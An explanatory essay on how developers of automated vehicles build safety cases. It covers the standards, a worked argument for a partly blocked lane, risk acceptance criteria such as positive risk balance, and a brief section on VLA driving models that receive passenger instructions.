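# Safety cases for automated vehicles with imperfect sensing and hardware failures

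## What a safety case is and which failures it must cover

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades, usually for a regulator to examine. Developers of automated vehicles now write them too, because they cannot justify the safety of a self-driving car by relying on an alert driver.

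Every safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and a context. Suppose a developer claims that its car will stop for pedestrians on a motorway. The evidence might be recordings of a thousand encounters, with a count of how often the sensors detected the person in time. The argument is the explanation of why those encounters resemble the ones that customers' cars will meet. The context is the set of conditions in which the claim holds. If the developer made all the recordings in dry weather, they don't support a claim about rain. Real cases have many layers. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how developers split the top claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each directly.

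The definition of a safety case has changed over time. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, quote their own 1998 definition, "a documented body of evidence", and a later one from the UK Ministry of Defence, "a structured argument". UL 4600, the 2020 standard for autonomous vehicles, repeats the ministry's wording. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found the automotive industry divided. Some companies used the safety case to store documents that development produces anyway, while others used it to explain why those documents show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The second approach is the useful one, because a complete set of documents can still give the reader no reason to believe that the car is safe.

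Even a good safety case can turn out to be wrong. Wagner and Carlan point out that the reasoning is usually inductive, so true premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Roads also change after the developer has finished writing the case.

### Where the practice came from

Accidents led to most of the early safety case requirements, at least in Britain. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to a licensing law two years later, which introduced the requirement to produce a safety case, according to Sujan and colleagues. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations of 1992 put some of the main recommendations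 into effect, according to the safety regulator's own review, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Safety cases came to the railways in 1994, after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham rail accident, and during a privatisation that divided responsibility among many companies. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

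Bloomfield and Bishop explain why many regulators responded to these accidents by setting goals and leaving operators to demonstrate that they had met them, instead of writing longer lists of rules. A company that follows every rule has met its legal duty, so if an accident happens anyway, the blame falls on the rules and whoever wrote them. Rules also go out of date as good practice changes, and because they are based on past experience, they suit industries with new technology poorly. This last problem is especially serious for automated driving, which had hardly any past experience to draw on.

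Nobody has shown empirically that safety cases work better than the alternatives. Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted them because it seemed obvious that reasoning about safety should be explicit, not because anyone had measured a reduction in accidents. They also note that airliners have an extremely low accident rate even though regulators certify them without requiring a safety case. The argument for safety cases therefore rests on plausibility, but it is fairly strong for a new kind of machine, because reviewers can only challenge reasoning that someone has written down.

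### What changes without a driver

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives or supervises at every moment. From Level 3 up, a system called an automated driving system does the whole driving task without supervision. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system signals them to. At Levels 4 and 5, the developer cannot count on anyone taking over.

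*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used to develop and release its first Level 3 system, and shows how the change affects the safety argument. It starts with a lane-keeping aid. If the aid suddenly turns the wheel sharply, the driver cannot keep the car in its lane, even with both hands on the wheel. The developer therefore caps the steering force, which requires no camera or knowledge of the traffic. With the cap in place, the aid may still let the car drift out of its lane, but an attentive driver will probably correct that. One such failure in every 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and a developer can demonstrate that rate with ordinary test drives.

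With an eyes-off system, the second half of that argument no longer holds. A cap on steering force still prevents a violent swerve, but nobody is there to correct a gentle drift across the lane marking. A Level 3 system can ask the person to take over, and if there is no response within a set time, it brings the car to a controlled stop in its lane (a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable state in which the trip can safely end). That helps when a traffic jam is clearing or rain is starting, but not when an obstacle is two seconds ahead. The developer therefore has to argue that every part that detects or reacts to a dangerous situation is dependable enough to do without the driver.

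In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The session records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the draft rules as relying more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks.

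The task is manageable because it is limited to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. BMW's system, the Personal Pilot L3, drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues use for their examples, the car may drive itself by day, by night and in tunnels, provided that the doors are closed and the seat belts fastened. It must not drive itself in rain or in construction sites, and it hands back control before the driver's exit. Each exclusion removes hazards that the safety case would otherwise have to cover. *Staying safe in an uncertain world*, a University of York blog post by Simon Burton of the car-parts supplier Bosch, says that if the developer cannot find a convincing argument for the whole domain, the developer has to shrink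 the domain until there is one.

A narrow domain also makes a product less attractive, which may be part of BMW's current difficulty. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported in November that BMW, citing weak demand, is not offering Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series, although development continues.

### Four sources of danger

A brake system that worked yesterday can fail during today's drive. Engineers call this a random hardware fault because nobody could have predicted when the part would fail. Software does not wear out, but a defect can be in the program from the day somebody writes it and do harm when circumstances trigger it. For example, a tracking program may crash when the car ahead leaves the lane and there is no vehicle left to follow. Both are called faults because a defect or breakdown has made a part depart from its specification,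 and somebody could in principle find and repair it.

In a performance insufficiency, the camera, computer and code all work as built, but the detector still makes an error, such as failing to pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. Failing to detect a hazard is called a miss, and detecting one that is not there is called a ghost. Carmakers usually classify such errors under "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of the standard ISO 21448. Werling and colleagues find this label misleading because nobody intends a car to overlook a pedestrian.

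A safety case must also cover failures in which every part meets the specification but the specification is wrong or incomplete. BMW's framework uses potholes as an example. If nobody specified that the car must slow for a bad road surface, it will hit a pothole at full speed even though no part is faulty. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults, would not catch the omission, because they take the specification as given and look for departures from it.

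These categories can overlap. The University of York's post recounts that when Volvo started testing in Australia in 2017, its system had learned to predict the paths of deer and elk but could not predict the movements of kangaroos. One could call that an insufficiency in the prediction software or a specification that left out kangaroos. Software defects and specification errors overlap too, because many of the faults that engineers find in software come from a poor description of what the program should do rather than from coding mistakes.

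A single event can have any of these origins. Take false braking, in which the car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind may run into it. Werling and colleagues list four possible causes:

- a bit flip, in which one binary digit in the hardware changes its value by accident;
- a null pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use data at an address that holds none;
- a classification error, in which a machine-learning component takes one thing for another;
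- a leftover error in a Kalman filter, the calculation that turns a series of noisy measurements into an estimate of where an object is and how fast it is moving.

The first is a hardware fault, the second a software defect, and the last two are performance insufficiencies. A bad specification could have the same effect. For example, someone might write a rule to brake for any object in the lane without considering drifting plastic bags.

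When a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind faces the same danger whether the cause is a hardware fault or a perception error. BMW's engineers therefore list hazards by what the car does and in which traffic situation. They leave causes for later because, for most dangerous behaviours of a Level 3 system, they cannot rule any out. A safety case that covers hardware faults thoroughly but barely covers perception puts no useful limit on how often the car will brake for no reason.

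The causes still need separate treatment later because the evidence for each is so different. Engineers can look up how often a type of component fails and measure how often a detector misses. They have no broadly accepted statistical method for software reliability, so they rely on disciplined development. For gaps in the specification, they have systematic searches and data from the road, but Werling and colleagues concede that they know of no method guaranteed to find every hazard. Specification gaps are the hardest of the four to rule out because engineers cannot count hazards they have not identified.

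### Why nobody can demand perfect sensing

Engineers cannot remove every perception error from an automated vehicle by testing and fixing it. For example, BMW's framework includes a requirement that the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 m, with an error of at most 1 m in the direction of travel. Werling and colleagues say that current perception systems cannot meet this with a probability of one. If engineers test long enough, they will find a violation. They can improve the detector and test again, but some combination of light, weather, clothing and background will always remain untried. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 are supposed to resolve any error they identify. That is reasonable for a braking circuit, but if they waited for a perception system to have no misses left, they would never release the car.

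Every sensor has physical limits set by how it works, and the algorithms that interpret its noisy output are also imprecise. A developer therefore has to keep a requirement such as "shall detect", admit that the system will sometimes violate it, and argue that the violations are rare enough, or harmless enough, for the total risk to stay acceptable. Insisting on perfection would prevent any release, and writing the requirement without addressing violations would hide the problem. BMW's criterion for acceptable risk is a positive risk balance, which means that using the system causes less harm on average than human driving in the same conditions.

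Two kinds of uncertainty must be addressed in an argument about rates. One is random variability, or aleatoric uncertainty. Whether a pedestrian steps into the lane or the brakes fail is a matter of chance, and collecting more data makes neither event less likely. The other is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data does reduce. For example, a car needs the diameter of its wheels to calculate its speed. Just after starting, it has only a rough value, which improves with every measurement along the way.

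A single number can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a sensor has detected all 1,000 pedestrians in a test. Whether it misses the next one is random. Its long-run miss rate is fixed but unknown, and the test shows that the rate is probably small, not that it is zero. Werling and colleagues admit that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart, but they do not think the distinction matters much, because probability theory can combine both into a single estimate of risk. The distinction matters more when that estimate is too high. If most of the estimated risk comes from random misses, the engineers need a better system, but if most of it comes from ignorance of the miss rate, more testing may be enough.

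### A partly blocked lane

Werling and colleagues work through a situation that shows how these problems combine. An automated car is following another vehicle in a motorway traffic jam. A third vehicle has stopped between two lanes, partly in the car's path. The vehicle ahead steers around it, but if the automated car stays in the middle of its lane, it hits the stopped vehicle. Werling and colleagues warn that they made their examples somewhat less realistic, especially in the numbers, to keep them clear.

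A failed brake could cause this collision, as could a software crash just as the vehicle ahead moves aside. The sensors could detect the protruding corner too late or place it slightly to one side of its true position. A vehicle that blocks the whole lane is generally easier to detect. The specification might also tell the car to stop for vehicles in its lane without saying how much of a vehicle must be in the lane to count.

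## Laying out the argument and choosing the standards

The partly blocked lane is one hazard among many, and the argument about it alone has to cover brakes, software, sensors and the specification. Engineers who wrote all of this as continuous prose would soon lose track of which evidence supports which claim, so many draw the argument as a diagram. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists two widely used notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

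A GSN diagram starts with a claim at the top and branches downwards until it reaches evidence. It has six kinds of element:

- a goal is a claim, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate";
- a strategy explains how the engineers split a goal into smaller ones, for example one for each hazard;
- a solution is a piece of evidence that directly supports a goal;
- a context tells the reader how to interpret a goal or strategy, for example by defining the control system;
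- an assumption is something that must be true for the argument to hold;
- a justification explains why a claim or a step in the argument is acceptable.

The diagram makes gaps easier to see, because a goal with nothing beneath it stands out, but it does not make the reasoning sound. An engineer can cite a worthless test as a solution, and the diagram will not reveal the problem. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that GSN is good for presenting an argument but does not address the assurance process behind it.

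### One branch, from claim to evidence

Werling and colleagues' example fits GSN well, although they do not draw it in that notation. The top goal is that the system achieves a positive risk balance. The strategy is to argue hazard by hazard and give each hazard a share of the permitted risk. One resulting goal is that the system avoids colliding with a partly blocking vehicle. The context for this goal is the system's operational design domain and a stationary vehicle between two lanes. The goal also includes a limit on failures of at most 5 in every 10 million such encounters.

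To meet this goal, the engineers propose three channels, each a complete path from sensing to a braking request. One uses radar, one uses a camera, and one uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car makes an emergency stop when at least two channels request it. A natural strategy for the next level of the argument is to follow the chain from the sensors to the brakes, which gives four smaller goals.

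| Goal | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At least two channels detect the vehicle in time | 1,000 re-enactments on a test track, in which the channels missed the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times | The channels miss independently of one another |
| The car knows where its lane is | 2,000 hours in real traffic without a failure of lane estimation | Smaller lane errors do not matter in this scenario |
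| The voting software passes on the braking request | Static code analysis, and tests that run every line and branch of the code | Software this simple works as specified |
| The car stops within the planned distance | A statistical model of the braking error | The car brakes at a constant 7 m/s² |

Some assumptions apply to the whole branch. For example, the engineers assume that monitoring catches extreme weather and broken components, so that these almost never coincide with a blocked lane. They also assume that the re-enactments resemble real encounters. The second assumption is well supported because they drew the test speeds, angles and positions from statistics that customers' cars recorded.

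Independence is harder to defend. The justification is that the sensors work on different physical principles and the developers trained each channel's neural network on separate data. But Werling and colleagues also point out that radar and lidar algorithms sometimes struggle to tell a stationary object, such as the blocking vehicle, from the background.

Even if the channels are independent, the evidence isn't good enough. After a correction for the limited number of tests, the three miss rates are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. (Werling and colleagues print them ten times smaller in this example, which doesn't match their own counts.) At those rates, two or more channels would miss the vehicle in about 11 of every million encounters, roughly 20 times the permitted number. In the example's full simulation, which also counts late detections, this one scenario would cause severe or fatal injuries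 more than seven times as often as human drivers do in all traffic-jam scenarios combined.

The engineers in the example therefore have to change the car. They reject a lower top speed because customers could then use the system much less often. The recorded data show that vehicles end up between the lanes because the neighbouring lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. This adds a goal to the diagram, and that goal needs its own evidence. Werling and colleagues recommend going through this loop early, using assumptions from previous projects where test results are missing. A developer who writes the safety case only at the end would find the same problem when the design is much more expensive to change.

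### What the standards ask for and leave open

No single standard covers the whole branch. Developers usually combine several, and they have to know where each one stops.

ISO 26262 deals with faults. Its third part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), requires developers to define the system, analyse its hazards and write a concept for dealing with them. Developers use a table to assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how often the situation occurs, how severe the injuries would be and whether someone could still prevent them. The level sets how rigorous development must be. The partly blocked lane is rated B, which for the voting software requires the code analysis and line-by-line tests listed above. The standard does not cover performance insufficiencies or gaps in the specification, such as the missing pothole rule.

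The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO is drafting its successor. A twelve-week ballot on one part of the draft, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, opened on 14 October 2026. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out, so developers of many of today's projects can keep using the 2018 edition.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers performance insufficiencies and gaps in the specification. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. Developers should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The engineers already know about the blocked lane, so they should improve detection or change how the car drives. They also have to search for similar situations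 that nobody has thought of. The standard describes measures for both tasks but gives little help with calculating how good each sensor has to be. ISO started a study of a working draft for the second edition in July 2026.

ISO covers machine learning in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. According to Werling and colleagues, it also doesn't distinguish between integrity levels when recommending methods, so a developer cannot tell from it what an ASIL D network needs beyond an ASIL B one. ISO plans a series of full standards on the same subject. It registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on 7 October 2026, and that part will only define terms and concepts.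 According to ISO, the second part will set general requirements that later parts can refine for specific methods.

UL 4600 covers the contents of the safety case itself. Wagner and Carlan describe it as a set of prompts of the form "Have you considered this?". It also requires developers to work out how each change to the system affects the case and to monitor in operation whether the claims still hold, but it leaves the choice of methods to them. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites a 2023 edition, published three years after the original.

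ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), comes closest to covering the whole process, from setting a risk limit through design and validation to operation. It gives guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including a layered structure for the safety case. The main text is fewer than 40 pages long, followed by more than 100 pages of non-binding annexes, mostly examples. The examples show several ways to set a risk limit, but developers still have to choose and defend their own. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, less than eight months after publishing it.

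### One framework or two

BMW's engineers have three main complaints about these standards. The first is that ISO 26262 cannot handle parts with known error rates. It gives developers a way to calculate how often hardware will break at random, but no similar method for a detector that misses two vehicles in 1,000.

ISO 26262 lets developers meet an ASIL D requirement with two sufficiently independent ASIL B parts, provided that each part fulfils the original requirement by itself. A camera channel that occasionally misses a vehicle doesn't fulfil it. Oddly, then, developers get no reduction for having three redundant channels and must build each one to the original grade.

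For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests that developers turn a risk limit for the vehicle into performance figures that they can verify for each component. In the example, that means getting from 5 failures in 10 million encounters to a permitted miss rate for each sensor channel. Werling and colleagues treat this as the hardest step, but find the standard vague on how to do it and say that it only mentions the essential statistical methods. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't help either, because it assumes that someone has already set the target for the machine-learning component.

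They also object to the duplicated work. The voting logic protects the car both when one channel's computer crashes and when one channel overlooks the vehicle. Under two frameworks, the developers would describe it in two safety concepts with different vocabulary and keep both up to date. Work that falls between the two standards may have nobody responsible for it.

The ASIL table also has a problem of its own, because it has a fixed level of acceptable risk built in, while under positive risk balance the acceptable risk varies between operational design domains. The table may therefore give too lenient a grade on roads where people drive very safely. Werling and colleagues suggest publishing failure rates for each grade and letting developers set the risk limit separately, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does.

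One reason to keep the frameworks apart is that performance insufficiencies need different measures from faults. According to Werling and colleagues, this is the reason given in ISO 21448 for its separate terminology. The separation also works well for cars with an attentive driver, which are still the great majority. A supplier of brake controllers has little use for a fault standard that also covers pedestrian detection.

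BMW's argument is convincing for Level 3 and above, where the same design has to cope with both kinds of failure. It is weaker as a case for merging the standards for everyone, because BMW got its system approved under the existing ones. It used a single list of hazards and a single safety concept, and showed how these met each standard. The existing standards still make the work harder and leave gaps.

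The current drafts keep the two standards separate. The draft of ISO 26262 Part 8 still excludes what it calls nominal performance, and the draft second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* still excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/TS 5083, published a month after BMW's paper, may help with the missing calculation because it includes an example of validation through computed collision rates, although this example, like the others in the document, is optional.

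### How published templates divide the claim

Developers can start from a published template. Wagner and Carlan compare several, including their own Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. They conclude that the others fit inside theirs, as a framework's designers might be expected to, but their descriptions show how differently companies divide the same top claim.

Aurora, which develops self-driving vehicles, took over its safety case framework from Uber's self-driving unit. The framework has five main claims. The vehicle must be proficient in normal operation, fail-safe, and resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company must be trustworthy and keep evaluating and improving the vehicle and its safety processes.

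The Open Autonomy framework has three branches. "Live It Right" covers the organisation and its safety culture, "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers operation on the road. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) starts from the absence of unreasonable risk and divides the argument into the hardware platform, driving behaviour, and deployment and operations. Waymo also separately assesses how credible the arguments and evidence are.

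The University of York has published two sets of guidance. SACE covers a whole autonomous system in its environment, including what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component and provides GSN patterns for arguing that the component meets its assigned safety requirements. In the blocked-lane branch, AMLAS could structure the argument that the camera network misses the vehicle no more often than its target allows. The safety case would still have to justify that target at the level of the whole car.

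The choice of template affects where evidence goes. In Aurora's framework, evidence about a channel that fails to detect the vehicle would probably go under proficiency, and evidence about a channel whose computer has failed under fail-safety. This resembles the division between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 and has the same drawback. The voting logic matters to both claims, so the developers have to link it to both. The Open Autonomy framework puts both failures under "Engineer It Right", which suits BMW's approach better, but one branch then has to hold nearly all the technical argument.

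Templates also differ in what they omit. Wagner and Carlan's template did not yet cover cybersecurity when it was published. A British framework for vehicle trials, from Zenzic, has a separate line of argument for security threats but provides no GSN diagram to build on.

### Cars that take spoken or written instructions

These templates were designed for cars whose passengers do not tell them how to drive. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single AI model that takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and explanations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new kind of hazard that these instructions create. If a passenger tells the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it, the car could cause harm by obeying, even if every part is working and it has detected the pedestrian.

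RAISE, a method by Yu and colleagues, extends the hazard analysis that developers following ISO 26262 already use. Analysts go through nine situations, such as intersections, overtaking and reversing, and ask what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. They then do the same for safe instructions and write down what the car should do. The results go into two GSN patterns, which have placeholders that developers fill in for their own system. One pattern is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts adequate ones. Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

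The useful addition is to count refusing a safe instruction as a failure, as well as obeying an unsafe one. Yu and colleagues include refusals because a car that rejects safe instructions may collect too many penalty points, but this is a rather weak reason, since the points depend on how the simulator scores driving. There are better reasons; for example, a passenger who smells smoke and asks the car to pull over needs it to comply.

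Under RAISE, the car must still detect the pedestrian behind it to refuse to reverse, so the rejection argument needs the same kind of evidence about missed detections as the blocked-lane branch. People can also phrase one dangerous request in countless ways, and a list of nine driving situations does not show that the model will recognise every phrasing. According to its safety case, the SimLingo system runs in a simulator, so the case is an example of how to structure such an argument, not evidence that a real car would be safe.

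### Templates and form-filling

Developers use templates such as RAISE because a template may cover hazards they might have overlooked. A common structure also helps reviewers who read cases from several companies, and it lets a new company plan its safety work before it has any test results. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of their argument because they think safety should not be a competitive advantage, but they don't intend to publish their templates for the underlying documents.

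A template that fits every vehicle cannot include much detail about any particular one. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge this. They kept their template general and focused it on processes, leaving developers to add the details of their own vehicle. One of its goals, "Our Safety Verification activities conform with MIL-STD-882E", refers to an American military safety standard. A company could support that goal with an audit report without examining how its radar and lidar handle stopped vehicles.

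If a company treats every goal this way, it ends up with the kind of document store Sujan and colleagues found at some carmakers. A template can remind engineers to ask whether the three channels miss objects independently of one another. To answer that question, they need to know how radar and lidar algorithms handle stationary objects, and they need to run tests.

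## Setting the risk limit and dividing it among hazards

The templates help developers argue that the remaining risk is low enough, but developers still have to decide what "low enough" means. They need a risk limit for the whole vehicle, called a risk acceptance criterion, and a way to divide it among the hazards. The limit for the partly blocked lane, 5 failures in every 10 million encounters, is calculated from the whole-vehicle limit and would have been different if that limit were different.

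### A limit taken from human driving

BMW's criterion, positive risk balance, comes from a German government ethics commission. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the commission concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen accept the criterion as a minimum but object to relying on it alone.

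To turn the criterion into a number, Werling and colleagues count injuries at three levels: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. In their example, people suffer 750 light, 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving. The human rate for severe or worse injuries is therefore

(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or about one in every 6.7 million hours. The rate for deaths alone is 10⁻⁸ per hour. The system has to beat human drivers at each level, so a developer cannot make up for extra deaths by preventing light injuries.

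The system's rates must also be lower than the corresponding human rates by a safety factor, which Werling and colleagues specify only as greater than one. With a factor of two, the limit for severe or worse injuries would be 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Views differ widely on how large the factor should be. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues, which suggested that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for releasing automated cars once they are about 10% safer, because any measurable improvement in safety saves lives. Some people would accept more deaths at first to speed up development. Koopman and Widen object that this puts today's road users at risk for a future benefit that may not arrive.

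The argument for early release is strong if the 10% improvement is real. But relying on such a small margin requires knowing both the human rate and the system's rate to within a few per cent, and nobody knows them that well before release. Requiring a larger margin partly compensates for this uncertainty.

### Which human drivers to compare with

In the United States, a fatal crash happens about once in every 3.6 million hours of driving, according to Scientific American. BMW's example has one death in every 100 million hours. A developer who used the American average for a traffic-jam system would allow nearly 30 times as many deaths as BMW's example does. The comparison is rough, since BMW's numbers are illustrative and one figure is for fatal crashes while the other is for deaths. Still, a large gap is plausible, because cars in a motorway jam move slowly and rarely meet pedestrians.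 *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) advises developers to use figures for the system's own operational design domain instead of a national fatality rate. Within Pennsylvania alone, the fatality rate per mile varies by a factor of about five depending on the type of road, according to Koopman and Widen.

The cars have to be comparable too. A new automated car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose this feature makes the new car 20% safer than the average car, and switching on the automated driver then makes it 10% more dangerous. The car is still 12% safer than average, but its owner would be safer driving it by hand. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a 2023 analysis in which Goodall estimated that early users of a feature that drivers have to supervise had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

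BMW's definition of positive risk balance seems to rule out a risk subsidy, because it requires that switching the system on reduces the risk. But the calculation could still allow one, because it relies on public accident statistics, which mostly describe older cars with less equipment. To rule it out, BMW would need injury rates for people driving recent cars of a similar kind.

Developers also have to decide whether to count crashes involving drunk and distracted drivers when setting the limit. If 3 of the 10 deaths in BMW's example involved drunk drivers, excluding those deaths would lower the limit for deaths by about 30%. One reason to include them is that people who have been drinking might take the automated car instead of driving. This reason applies to a robotaxi but not to a Level 3 car, whose user must be fit to take over.

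All these comparisons require both accident records and the distance or time driven in the same conditions. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that public crash reports on automated vehicles do not include the distance driven.

### Limits that look beyond the average

The car industry's standards use another criterion, absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", without giving a number. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that in practice carmakers go through the hazards one by one and consider the car safe if no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. American regulators use a similar idea for recalls, looking for a defect or behaviour that they can link to a pattern of accidents.

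This approach can catch a specific flaw that a good average would hide, but it can miss a car that drives slightly badly everywhere. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Regulators might find no defect that justifies a recall, yet the roads could become more dangerous because most drivers today are older and safer.

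Developers can also compare the system with a careful and competent human driver, which is the benchmark in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. This benchmark excludes drunk and distracted drivers, and investigators can apply it to a single crash by asking whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. But this driver is hypothetical and has no accident statistics, so developers have to model how the driver would react. Waymo has such a model, but according to Koopman it only considers reactions once a conflict is directly observable. Koopman would also ask whether the car had slowed down beforehand, for example near a crowd of pedestrians. That is a sensible addition, because careful drivers avoid many accidents by acting before a conflict is visible.

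Mobileye, an automated-driving supplier, limits both the average failure rate and individual risks. Five of its researchers published this approach in 2024 in *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*. Two of them, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), summarise it as two principles in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*. First, the system's mean time between failures must be at least as long as that of human drivers. Second, the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, and its provider must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

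A mean time between failures is one divided by a failure rate, so the first principle is positive risk balance in another form. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) puts the figure for human drivers at about 50,000 hours, counting accidents with injuries as failures. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper with Mobileye co-authors, sets a much higher goal of one to ten million hours between collisions. These numbers mean little until the developer defines failure, because only some definitions include a car braking for no reason without hitting anyone.

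In a 2025 talk, Shashua used the example of a baby lying on the road to explain why the second principle is needed, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*. This is so rare that a car that failed to stop could still have an excellent average safety record. But people expect a driver to respond properly even to very rare events, and engineers can easily reproduce this one on a test track. Mobileye therefore classes the risk as unreasonable, whereas it classes the risk of two tyres going flat at once as reasonable.

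The example is convincing, but many hazards lie between a baby on the road and two flat tyres, and Mobileye's 2024 principles leave the provider to draw the line. If the provider discloses where the line is, outsiders can object, but it may still be in the wrong place. Elsewhere, Mobileye argues that regulators should define reasonable risk for driving decisions. A car on a residential street with parked cars on both sides could avoid almost any accident by crawling along, but it would block traffic. Engineers cannot determine by measurement how much risk to accept for the sake of speed.

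The two principles are also less strict than the company's earlier language suggested. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) started from the view that society was unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines. Under the 2024 principles, a system may cause some deaths, as long as it does no worse than people on average and the deaths do not come from unreasonable risks.

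### Gains for some people and losses for others

A good average can hide a harmful shift in risk. Koopman and Widen show this with a hypothetical case in which automated cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. Koopman cites American figures of about 40,000 road deaths a year, including 7,500 pedestrians. In the hypothetical case, there would be about 20,000 deaths, including 15,000 pedestrians. Deaths among other road users would fall by about 27,500, while pedestrian deaths would rise by 7,500. Car occupants would get most of the benefit, and pedestrians would face more danger even if they never used such a car. A 2020 European Commission report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before.

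Supporters of early release reply that a good system should not be held back because it is imperfect. In this example, keeping the cars off the road would lead to 20,000 more deaths a year overall. Koopman mainly answers that the public will not accept such a trade, which is a prediction about public opinion and not a moral argument. Koopman also agrees that saving lives overall is good and calls these examples extreme.

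The objection is most useful before release, when a developer who finds a higher risk to pedestrians may be able to fix it without giving up the other benefits. If no fix exists, whether to accept that risk in return for the benefits is a political decision that calculations in a safety case cannot justify. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, because anyone who divides road users into enough groups will find one whose injuries rose by chance. For a traffic-jam system, the groups might include people in the cars behind, motorcyclists riding between lanes and people standing next to broken-down vehicles.

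### Whether a good average excuses a negligent failure

If a driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, a court does not acquit them because they had gone 40 years without an accident. Koopman and Widen want to hold automated drivers to the same standard. They argue that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle anyone to commit one homicide. They also discuss a Tesla recall over a feature that let cars roll through stop signs. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, they argue, the manufacturer should lobby to change the law instead of breaking it.

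This is convincing for behaviour that engineers programmed deliberately or knew about and left in place. It is harder to apply to a rare perception error. An attentive driver in a traffic jam would hardly ever run into a stationary vehicle, so if BMW's car did, the crash would look negligent. Yet the limit for the blocked lane is not zero, and no developer could show that such crashes will never happen. A developer can promise that no known pattern of these crashes remains that it could reasonably fix, and that any other such crashes will be rarer than the limit. Whether a victim should receive compensation is a separate question, and a good average safety record is no reason to refuse it.

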